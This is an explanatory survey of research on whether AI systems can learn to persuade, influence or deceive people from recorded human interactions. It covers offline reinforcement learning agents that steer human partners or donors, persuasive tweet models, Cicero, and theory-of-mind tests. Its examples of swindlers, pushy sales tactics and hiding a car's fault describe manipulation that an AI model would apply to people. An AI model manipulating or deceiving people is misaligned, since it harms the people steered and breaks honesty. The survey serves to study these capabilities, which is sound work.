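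One of the nine kinds of fault closely resembles the example of stories and facts. Judging from the records, a control should be moved one way, but the repair requires moving it the other way. Astra found a working repair in 56% of these cases, Sol in 39% and Opus in 38%. Another kind involves a treatment that helps one subgroup and harms the rest, much as a joke can win over one listener and offend another. Astra repaired 6% of these cases, and Sol and Opus repaired none. However, these cases also contained a second, unrelated fault, and no model was good at repairing two faults at once.

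On the same task, a simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested them in that order, and repaired nearly as many systems as Astra. So misleading correlations can still be a decent guide to what to test first, as long as one checks the results.

Somewhat older models were clearly worse at working out which variables affected which. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse at this than a standard statistical algorithm, and that GPT-5.4 scored about the same as random guessing.

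### Mistaking one's own words for evidence

A model that learned from recordings may also misread a conversation it takes part in. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this problem self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert that don't include this knowledge learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

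Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random, as likely as not the wrong one, and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because a prize has followed every choice in the recordings:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The expert's choice of box 1 was evidence that the prize was there. The model's own choice is not evidence of where the prize is, but nothing makes a system that only continues sequences treat the two choices differently.

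In a sales conversation, the hidden fact might be the customer's state of mind. Suppose experienced sellers mention a discount only when they see a customer wavering, and a sale often follows. If a model trained on transcripts of these conversations mentions a discount to a customer who isn't interested, the new conversation resembles one with a wavering customer. The model then asks for a signature, which makes the transcript look even more like a sale that is about to close.

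Ortega and colleagues simulated the effect over repeated choices, using a five-armed slot machine and an expert who tended to pull the best arm. A model that treated its own past choices as the expert's tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong arm. A version that treated its choices as interventions, and so learned only from the payouts, tried more arms and found the best one.

How much this matters depends on what the model can observe. Ortega and colleagues note that in language the hidden information might be a writer's intention or emotional state. The distortion is small if the other person's words make that plain, as when a customer corrects the mistake at once by writing "I'm not interested." It can be large if the replies are ambiguous, as a polite customer's may be, and the model has no way to learn more.

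A bigger model or more recordings won't fix self-delusion, because even a perfect predictor of the recordings would have it. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, and show that training a model on the results of its own actions helps. They used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings were the same in every game, while the other five changed each time and were known only to the recorded experts. After imitating the experts, a small model was far too confident that its guesses had opened the lock. Further training on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, reduced a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model still had no way to know the five changing settings.

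Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem in planning. In their example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart later. A model that imitates the winners will start with a heart two times out of three, even though it could win every game by choosing three diamonds. A model trained on mediocre persuaders might likewise avoid an opening that works only with skilful follow-up, even though it would be capable of the follow-up.

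Some evidence suggests that real language models rely too heavily on their own past output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted mistakes into the record of their earlier answers. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more inserted ones, and larger models were no better in this respect. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect. This isn't quite self-delusion, since the task had no hidden facts, but it suggests that deliberate reasoning can overcome a model's tendency to continue a pattern.

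Ortega and colleagues conclude that recordings of an expert are not in general enough for learning to act like the expert. Their remedy requires a live expert who says, at each point, what they would have done. The apparently contrary results of Lampinen and colleagues are consistent with this conclusion, because their recorded expert began each episode knowing no more than the learner would, so everything behind its choices was in the recording. By the same reasoning, arguments between strangers on an internet forum should be better training material than transcripts of face-to-face sales, because the person arguing on the forum saw little more than the text the model sees.

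### What the records leave out

Private thoughts are the most obvious omission from recordings. Someone who says "you've convinced me" may be persuaded, or may just want to end the conversation. People write about their thoughts afterwards, as when a fraud victim describes the moment they became suspicious, but usually nobody has a transcript of the same conversation to compare with the account. Novels give both the dialogue and the thoughts, but both are invented. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* shows that a person's unrecorded knowledge biases what a machine learns from logs of their interaction. The paper proposes a statistical correction based on the person's previous action, which works under certain assumptions.

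Recordings also tend to stop too early to show whether influence lasted. A transcript may end with a signed contract and omit the cancellation a week later. A ChangeMyView thread can show that someone conceded an argument, but not whether they still agreed the next month. A model trained on such records would learn which approaches produce immediate agreement. Immediate agreement is all that matters in a one-off fraud, but learning how to get it is poor preparation for keeping someone's trust.

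Failures are less likely than successes to leave a record. Suppose swindlers try a trick 1,000 times and it works on 100 people. If half of the successes end up in a court report or a memoir, but only one failure in 50 does, the written record contains 50 successes and 18 failures. The trick appears to work 74% of the time when it really works 10% of the time. Correcting the figure would require knowing how much more often successes are recorded than failures, not just that they are. Forums are less selective, because they keep the arguments that changed nobody's mind alongside those that did. A company that records all its sales calls also has the failures, though it may not share them.

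Written transcripts omit tone of voice, timing and facial expression, some of which video preserves. When a speaker sees a frown and changes the subject, the transcript leaves out what prompted the change. The frown is then a confounder, like the listener's attitude in the example of stories and facts.

Until recently there were also hardly any records of machines influencing people. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed dataset limits what a system can learn, however large it is. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped launch quantum physics, couldn't have predicted the result. Most persuasion is less novel, since people have flattered and bargained with one another for as long as they have written anything down. But a customer may react differently to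 a compliment from a machine, and a tactic that requires answering within a second, at any hour, for months, has no human precedent. In those cases, a model has to extrapolate from human behavior or learn from what its own users do.

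## Learning to influence people from recorded interactions

How much a system can learn about influence from a fixed set of recordings depends partly on how it uses them. Plain imitation learning copies everything the recorded people did. Filtered imitation copies only the episodes that ended well. Offline reinforcement learning estimates how much each action helps and picks the actions with the highest estimates, even if nobody in the recordings combined them.

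Suppose a system has three recordings of people selling a used car.

| Seller opens by | Customer | Seller then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the customer's old car | Complains about repair bills | Defends the price | No sale |
| Listing the car's features | Complains about repair bills | Offers a warranty | Sale |
| Listing the car's features | Shrugs | Defends the price | No sale |

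A system that copies all three recordings will list features two times out of three and respond to a complaint about repair bills with a warranty half of the time. If new customers react like the recorded ones, it will sell to one in three, just as the recorded sellers did. A system that copies only the successful sale will always list features and always respond to the complaint with a warranty. It will sell to half of its customers, because listing features brings up repair bills only half of the time, and it has no example of how to respond to a shrug. The best approach is to ask about the old car and then offer a warranty. No recorded seller did both, but each step appears in the recordings.

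### Estimating the value of an action

Offline reinforcement learning finds this approach by working backwards from the sale. It gives each action a value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward it expects from taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing well from then on. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the situation that followed, *a′* is any action available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a sale is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, offering a warranty after the complaint is worth 1, because a sale follows at once. Asking about the old car earns no immediate reward, but it led to the complaint, where the best response is worth 1, so asking is worth 0.9. Listing features is worth 0.45, because it led to the complaint only half the time.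 So the system will start by asking, even though the only seller who did so did not make a sale.

The formula can give badly wrong values to actions that nobody tried. When the system looks for the best response to the complaint, the options include, for example, insulting the customer's old car. No recording shows what an insult leads to, so its value is a neural network's estimate with no data behind it. If that estimate happens to be 3, the system will rank the insult above the warranty, and the inflated value will also raise the values of earlier steps. A system that could practise would correct the estimate after insulting a customer and losing the sale, but a system that has only recordings has no data to correct it.

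A method called conservative Q-learning deals with this by adding a penalty, which training tries to make small:

$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{recorded}})\right)$$

The logarithm is close to the highest value among all the actions, so reducing it lowers whichever estimates are highest. Subtracting the recorded action's value keeps the penalty from lowering that value too. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If the only options are the warranty, with a value of 1, and the insult, with a value of 3, the part in brackets is 2.13. Lowering the insult's value to 0 reduces it to 0.31.

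The penalty doesn't prevent the system from asking about the old car and then offering a warranty, because recorded sellers did each of these things in the relevant situation. The system can combine familiar moves in new sequences, but it is unlikely to invent a tactic whose parts nobody has ever used, because the penalty discourages unfamiliar moves. Any confounding in the recordings also carries over into its value estimates.

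### Influence in a cooking game

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) is the most direct test of whether this works on people. It uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, as many times as they can. At each time step, a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

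The researchers recorded 20 games between pairs of people playing normally. In 5 more games, one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, and the other didn't know about the reward. The researchers then rescored the recordings under new rules and trained an agent on them. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. The recordings contained no successful attempts to influence a partner towards these new goals.

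Ten people then played with the trained agents, for a total of 30 games per method in each kitchen. For comparison, they played with an agent that copied all the recordings, one that copied the ten highest-scoring games, and one that had practised in a simulator with a population of other agents. The offline reinforcement learning agent outscored all of these under both the normal and the new rules. Its lead over the copying agents was larger under the new rules.

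In the kitchen where the partner's deliveries counted double, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner put down the onion they were carrying and plated the soup. Hong and colleagues confirmed that nobody in the recordings had done what the agent did. The recordings did contain parts of it, such as a player picking up a plate by mistake and leaving it on a counter. If another player elsewhere in the recordings took a nearby plate, the value estimates can link the two events, as they link the question and the warranty in the car example.

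A higher score could also mean that the agent was just better at cooking. The researchers point out that pairs scored much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which suggests that the partners were adapting. But this is weak evidence, because any pair will score little at the start while the first soup cooks.

Their other experiment had a better control. It used kitchens in which players could get in each other's way, and tomato soups again counted double. The agent also had to infer what its partner was trying to do. A separate network learned to condense the last four steps into eight numbers useful for predicting the partner's next action. These numbers represented the partner's current strategy, and the agent included them in the situation *s* when estimating values. The agent learned to block its partner's path to the onions, and to return to its own work once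 the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes.

With human partners, this agent outscored the copying agent, ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and a version that received the same history but didn't separately learn to predict the partner. When Hong and colleagues replaced the human with a script that fetched onions whatever happened, all the agents scored about the same, so the advantage with humans probably came from changing what the humans did.

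However, the agent may have learned blocking from the recordings instead of discovering it. In each of the 20 recordings per kitchen, one player knew about the tomato bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The researchers did this to encourage the informed player to try to influence the other, so the recordings may well have included blocking. The researchers leave open whether one agent could both discover new tactics and adapt them to a partner's changing strategy.

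### Why conversation is harder

The plate shows that a system trained only on recordings can influence people in ways it has not seen. But the game made this fairly easy, because the first set of recordings had 30,000 steps (25 games of 1,200 steps each) from which to learn when to use just six actions. In conversation, a 20-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, so nearly everything a persuader could say is untried. Penalising untried actions would discourage almost all of it, unless the system can recognise when differently worded sentences serve the same purpose. Pretraining on text helps with this.

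The game also recorded a score, whereas the record of a conversation may not show whether anyone changed their mind. A player who walks towards the onions reveals their plan, but a polite customer may not. The partner had no reason to resist, since both players benefited from a high score and plating the soup did them no harm, whereas a car buyer who notices a seller steering their decision may leave.

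### Rewriting conversations with hindsight

A year later, the same researchers applied the method to dialogue in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024). They started with 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. Ordinary people aren't very good at this, so the recordings contained few successful tactics for the method to recombine.

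The researchers' solution relies on mistakes being easier to spot afterwards. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, read each finished conversation and suggest better lines for the persuader. Another copy of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 of the human conversations, then wrote how the conversation might have continued. Without fine-tuning, models made the donors too agreeable. To imitate difficult donors, the researchers wrote some continuations with a version trained on the least successful quarter of conversations. GPT-3.5 also estimated how much each imaginary donor would give. The new conversations made the dataset five times as large, and the researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with offline reinforcement learning.

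Fifteen people talked to the resulting agent and to several others, and could keep whatever they didn't donate. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per method with GPT-3.5 simulating the donors.

| How the agent learned | Average donation from people | Average donation from simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the best quarter of human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Copying the best quarter after adding rewritten conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
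| Offline reinforcement learning on conversations invented from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Offline reinforcement learning with rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The best agent's lead of five cents over the next best method means little with human donors, because their donations to it had a standard deviation of $0.75. The lead is clear only with simulated donors, half of whom were told to be unfriendly or sceptical. But GPT-3.5 played those donors, and it had also suggested the better lines and estimated the donations, so the agent may partly have learned what works on GPT-3.5.

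As in the cooking game, both versions that used reinforcement learning did better than both that copied successes. Hong and colleagues say the copying agents did worse because they had seen only conversations that went well. When a donor refused or had doubts, these agents became pushy or stuck to the same approach, for example by telling a second heartwarming story. In the examples the researchers chose to print, their own agent conceded to a sceptic that some charities waste money, then argued that this one doesn't. In a similar test on emotional support, again with 15 people, their agent reduced distress by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, while an agent that copied the best human conversations reduced it by 1.1.

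The human conversations supplied the donors' way of talking and the real donations. GPT-3.5, which had been post-trained as well as pretrained, wrote the improved lines. Except possibly during GPT-3.5's own training, the process did not involve trying lines on people and learning from the results.

### Learning from likes

Social media posts come with a public measure of how people reacted. Companies often post nearly the same message twice, and Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) used this in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. From 180 million tweets, they collected about 1.57 million pairs in which the same or a related account posted similar content within 45 days and one version got many more likes. Both tweets in most pairs came from the same account, which removes a confounder, since a famous brand gets more likes whatever it writes. One tweet could still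 have benefited from paid promotion or lucky timing.

A model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this data, correctly predicted which tweet of a pair did better 77% to 81% of the time, even for companies or dates that were not in its training data. GPT-4o, a much larger model, was right 60% to 62% of the time after seeing ten examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. The smaller model clearly learned something about reactions from the recordings that the larger one had not learned from general training.

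The evidence that the tuned model could also write better tweets is weaker. The judge was another model, which the researchers had trained on the whole dataset, including the test pairs. It gave the tuned model's tweets an average rating of 1304, compared with 1251 for GPT-4o, 1357 for the more popular human tweets and 979 for the less popular ones. The tuned model beat the popular human tweets on two tasks, but only by 2 and 14 points, and a 14-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. The tuned model and the judge had also learned from the same data, so they may make the same mistakes.

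Likes are a rough measure of persuasion, because people can enjoy a tweet without changing their minds or buying anything. The task also involves only a single message to a crowd, so it tests whether a model can choose and word a message, but not whether it can detect and respond to one person's doubts.

### Recorded talk and separate planning

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so they depend on promises that nobody has to keep. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a system Meta built to play the game by combining a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

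According to Meta (2022), developers pretrained Cicero's 2.7-billion-parameter language model on internet text and fine-tuned it on more than 40,000 human games. They automatically labelled the recorded messages with the moves that the players were planning, and the model learned to write messages that fit a given plan. During a game, a separate strategic engine, trained partly by self-play, supplied the plan. It used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, and chose Cicero's moves.

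Cicero learned from recorded conversations how people talk when they want an ally to do something, but much of its judgement about which goals to pursue came from planning and self-play. Its ranking doesn't show how much its messages contributed, since a strong tactician could do well with quite ordinary ones. Cicero is therefore better evidence that an AI system can learn usable negotiating language from recorded conversation than that it can learn all the skills of a negotiator that way.

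### Surpassing the people in the recordings

A system that learns only from people of average skill can still become better than they are if the recordings include outcomes, as the plate shows. Such recordings sometimes contain information that even professionals don't use. Singh and colleagues found only very weak correlations, from 0.04 to 0.21, between how much a large company's marketers spent on each of more than 1,000 advertisements and how well the advertisements did. Budgets are only a rough guide to what the marketers expected, but a system that learned from the results would not be limited by their judgement.

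A model trained only to predict what people do can also outperform them, by averaging out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated below a set limit. Models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model nearly always choose the move to which it assigns the highest probability. This works like a vote among the players. If 40% of them find the best move in a position and the rest are spread over ten different mistakes, the best move is still the most common one.

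The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves were less varied. They stress that the effect comes from removing errors and doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Persuaders may well share many of their mistakes. In the earlier example of stories and facts, facts worked better on everyone, but persuaders told stories to 80% of sympathetic listeners. A model that made the most common choice for each kind of listener would tell stories to sympathetic people and give facts to hostile ones. It would succeed 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), as often as the recorded persuaders did, while giving everyone facts would succeed 45% of the time.

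In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied averaging and two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They trained models on text about a fictional world, written by simulated experts who were often wrong. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, averaging produced a model that was right more than 80% of the time.

A model can also learn to follow whoever knows most about each topic. This worked even when experts shared misconceptions, as long as they wrote more about what they knew than about what they didn't. That condition is doubtful for persuasion, because people who sell sales courses have reason to write a lot about persuasion whether or not they are good at it.

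The hardest task was combining knowledge from several experts. The researchers asked questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple shortcut scored 20%. A manipulative equivalent might be selling insurance in a hospital by combining a nurse's knowledge of frightened patients with a salesperson's knowledge of closing a deal. But the experiment tested facts rather than conversational skill, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover discovering entirely new skills.

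Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factorise it, which is much harder. Likewise, a person can make a mistake without foreseeing it, but a model has to know them well enough to predict which mistake they will make.

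This applies to persuasion. A swindler has to produce only their own side of the conversation, and the victim's replies can surprise them. A model trained to predict the transcript scores better if it anticipates both sides, including when the victim becomes suspicious. Training therefore continues to reward a better understanding of victims after the model's understanding matches the swindler's.

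However, the argument is about what training rewards, not what it achieves. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't learn to factorise large numbers this way. Several commenters accepted that the reward for better prediction doesn't stop at human level, but disputed his further claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human". One pointed out that the best possible score on a task is little guide to the score a particular system will reach. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a later essay, compares AI systems with people, who at one level also predict what they will sense next. Knowing that a system learned by prediction is therefore not enough to tell whether its abilities are great or limited.

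A model that perfectly predicts sales transcripts wouldn't necessarily be a good seller. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play their mistakes. If the transcript so far shows a mediocre seller, the most likely continuation is more mediocre selling, however well the model can predict the customer's reactions. To use those predictions to make sales, the model needs something that favours successful replies over likely ones, such as an instruction or a value estimate. The predictions would also have to stay accurate for replies that the recorded sellers wouldn't have given.

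## Inferring what others believe

A model that predicts sales transcripts does better if it can work out what the customer believes. A customer who thinks a car has had one careful owner will ask different questions from one who has seen its service record. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and use these to predict what they will do. Deception relies heavily on this ability because, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a deceiver's plan includes another person's mistaken belief as one of its steps.

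### One story in three versions

The usual test is the false-belief task. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) gives an example. David and Marta buy wine. David puts it in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. When David comes home to get the wine, he will look in the garage because he doesn't know that Marta moved it. Someone who only keeps track of where the wine is will answer that he will look in the fridge.

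In the true-belief control, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer is the fridge. Without this control, a test-taker could pass by always naming the object's original location.

In a second-order version, the question is what one person believes about another person's belief. Marta knows that David was out, so she thinks that he thinks the wine is in the garage. If he saw her through a window without her noticing, he will go to the fridge, but she will still expect him to go to the garage. Bluffing requires this kind of reasoning. A seller hiding a fault in a car has to judge both whether the customer knows about the fault and whether the customer thinks the seller knows.

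### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski argued in 2023 that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. According to Keller and Eisenmann, he tested GPT-4 on 40 new false-belief stories, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis, and found that it solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to such stories. In one standard version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that these models probably did not have theory of mind.

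In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language. Critics objected that GPT-4 had probably seen many of the tests in training. On ToMBench, another 2024 test, which used newly written questions, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

### What the statistics of language supply

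These early studies mostly used a few commercial models, whose size and training data the companies kept secret. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 publicly downloadable models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) to find out how much of people's performance a learner could get from language alone.

The study used 12 scenarios like the wine story, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in whether David sees the move, whether the last sentence says that he "thinks" the wine is somewhere or "looks for" it, which place the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. Every passage mentions both places twice. A model therefore can't do well just by naming the first, last or most frequent place.

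Like Kouwenhoven and colleagues, they compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places as endings for the last sentence:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log \frac{p(\text{garage})}{p(\text{fridge})}$$

A positive value means the model gives the garage a higher probability than the fridge, and a negative value means the reverse. Trott and colleagues called a model sensitive to what David knows if its log-odds were reliably lower when he had seen the move. Fourteen of the 41 models met this criterion.

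Sensitivity is easier to achieve than accuracy. A model might have log-odds of −1 when David was away and −3 when he was present. Its log-odds change with what he knows, but they favour the fridge both times, so it gets only half of the passages right.

The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%. The 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, averaged 82.7%. The base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B were all among the top performers, and instruction tuning made no significant difference across the whole sample. Most of the ability the test measures seems to come from pretraining at this size.

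Accuracy rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, while the amount of training text had no significant independent effect. The best model trailed people by about eight points, so another tenfold increase might close the gap if the trend continued. This extrapolation is rough, since OLMo 2 13B beat a version more than twice its size. The largest models in the main comparison had only about 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so their failure to match people is weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

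Trott and colleagues also found that no model's probabilities could account for people's answers. What the character knew affected those answers much more than the probabilities would predict. The researchers suggest that physical experience, social interaction or innate constraints might explain the difference. Social interaction would fit the view that social skill takes practice, and innate constraints would fit the evolutionary view, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

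Models and people were both more likely to name the original place when the sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere than when it said that he "looks for" it. The size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. English speakers often use "thinks" when someone may be wrong, and a model can learn that association without following who saw what. However, a model that relied on the verb alone would get only half of the passages right, so the best models must have used more than the verb.

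### Confusing one character with another

Rivière and colleagues used the same passages to test OLMo 2 and Pythia models throughout training. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite the additional text. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so late in pretraining.

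At the end of the main pretraining stage, the two larger OLMo 2 models were above chance on false beliefs only when the sentence used "thinks". When it used "looks for", they usually chose the object's real location. Post-training made the 13-billion-parameter model much better at this harder version, although it had little effect on average accuracy in the larger sample.

When asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knows where it is, OLMo 2 13B tended to answer that she believed it was in the garage if the sentence used the word "thinks". It also leaned toward that answer when David had the false belief, as if she shared it. The model could report where the wine was at the start and the end, and who had moved it. But it often couldn't identify David as the person who had put the wine in its original location, even though it tracked his beliefs best.

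A persuader with this weakness would have trouble with a couple buying a car if only one of them had read about its accident in the service record. It might infer that one of them was unaware of the accident, but not which one, and reassure the wrong person.

### Tests of newer models

Strong models now do well on the classic tasks. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of task. Overall accuracy rose from 45–55% for Llama 2 models, released in 2023, to over 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, released in late 2025. On tasks that earlier benchmarks had used, average accuracy clustered between 90% and 100%. Most scores on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%.

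Questions about what another person perceives were far harder. Median accuracy was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models may have favored a particular wrong answer, such as one describing a scene from the wrong viewpoint. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but 62% on judging whether someone knows about something based on whether they have seen it, a task young children typically master.

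The test may make the models look worse than they are. Tong and colleagues required a single letter as the answer, so models couldn't reason in writing first, and they turned tasks designed around pictures or objects into text. The models' scores are compared with how often two trained annotators agreed on an answer, not with an ordinary human score. The annotators always agreed on the perception questions.

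A model can answer a question about a story correctly and still be wrong about who knows what. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also infer that Bob believes Alice expects the ball to be in the basket, which he has no reason to believe because he didn't see the move. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) designed *OmniToM* to expose such errors. Models must list what each character in a story believes, then label the beliefs by, for example, whether they are true and who has access to the information.

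Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81% of ordinary questions about the stories correctly, but scored 62% on listing beliefs. That score combines the share of its listed beliefs that matched a reference list with the share of the reference list it found. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and ninth at answering questions, so the two tests seem to measure somewhat different things. When labelling beliefs, the ten models were only 56% to 75% accurate on whether information was private, shared or public. A model sometimes answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing about an event.

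The 62% is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 73% when Bawatneh and colleagues checked them against human ones for 21 stories. GPT-5 judged whether beliefs matched, and replacing it with Llama 3.3 raised the models' scores by 14 to 19 points but changed their order little. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how far they fall short of people. The researchers also didn't test people on this task.

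In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with a game. Two copies of a model had to pick the same word from a list without communicating. To do this, they had to find a Schelling point, a choice that each expects the other to make. In one round, the first copy played a tailor and the second a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

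| What the players know | Expected choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches, which both jobs involve | Almost always succeeds | Succeed less than half of the time |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel, the surgeon's own word | Almost always succeeds | Succeed 20–30% of the time |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle, which fits neither job | Struggles unless told to consider what the other player knows | Succeed 10–30% of the time with that instruction and hardly ever without it |

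In the second condition, the tailor caused most of the failures by choosing "fabric" or "stitches" without accounting for what the surgeon didn't know. In the third, players tended to choose the word for their own job. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to coordinate.

This was a pilot study with ten scenarios, and most of the 14 models were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it in the game. It's also unclear how well people would do, because Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested pairs of people. A surgeon who knows nothing about the other player might reasonably choose "stitches".

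People don't always outperform models on the tests that do include human scores. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-4 performed at adult level on a set of higher-order questions, which ask what one person thinks another thinks. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test based on the private thoughts of role-playing models, on which even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs. None of the models in these tests was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the newest systems may have fewer of these weaknesses.

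### How models solve the task

A model might pass false-belief tests by remembering similar stories, using a mechanism specialised for beliefs, or using a more general mechanism. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tests these possibilities by comparing three tasks that look different but have the same structure.

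- *Belief.* Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where will Alice go to find it?
- *Photograph.* A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- *Code.* A Python program stores a copy of a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each task, a belief, a photograph or a copied list preserves an earlier state of the world, and the right answer describes that earlier state. Each task also had a control, in which Alice sees the move, the photographer takes the picture afterwards, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

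The researchers ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, on two prompts that differed in, for example, whether Alice sees the move. They then replaced one head's output in the second run with its output from the first and measured how much the answer changed. A large change means that the head carries information relevant to the difference between the prompts.

One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, detected whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. A later group retrieved the answer. Many heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks, and their patterns of effects correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 between tasks. Gemma 2 27B had a similar division between detection and retrieval.

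Sahin and colleagues then computed how the first group's output differed between outdated and current photographs, and added this difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other location by 23.2 points on its internal scale, compared with 20.9 for a difference computed from beliefs and 15.6 for one computed from code. Transfer to code was weaker. When the model answered questions about code, the differences computed from beliefs and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of the one computed from code. The mechanism is therefore partly shared, though the researchers don't rule out that it has other parts that handle only beliefs.

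Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep someone's belief separate from the facts. In a typical prompt, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. They found one component that holds a colour and another that determines whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality.

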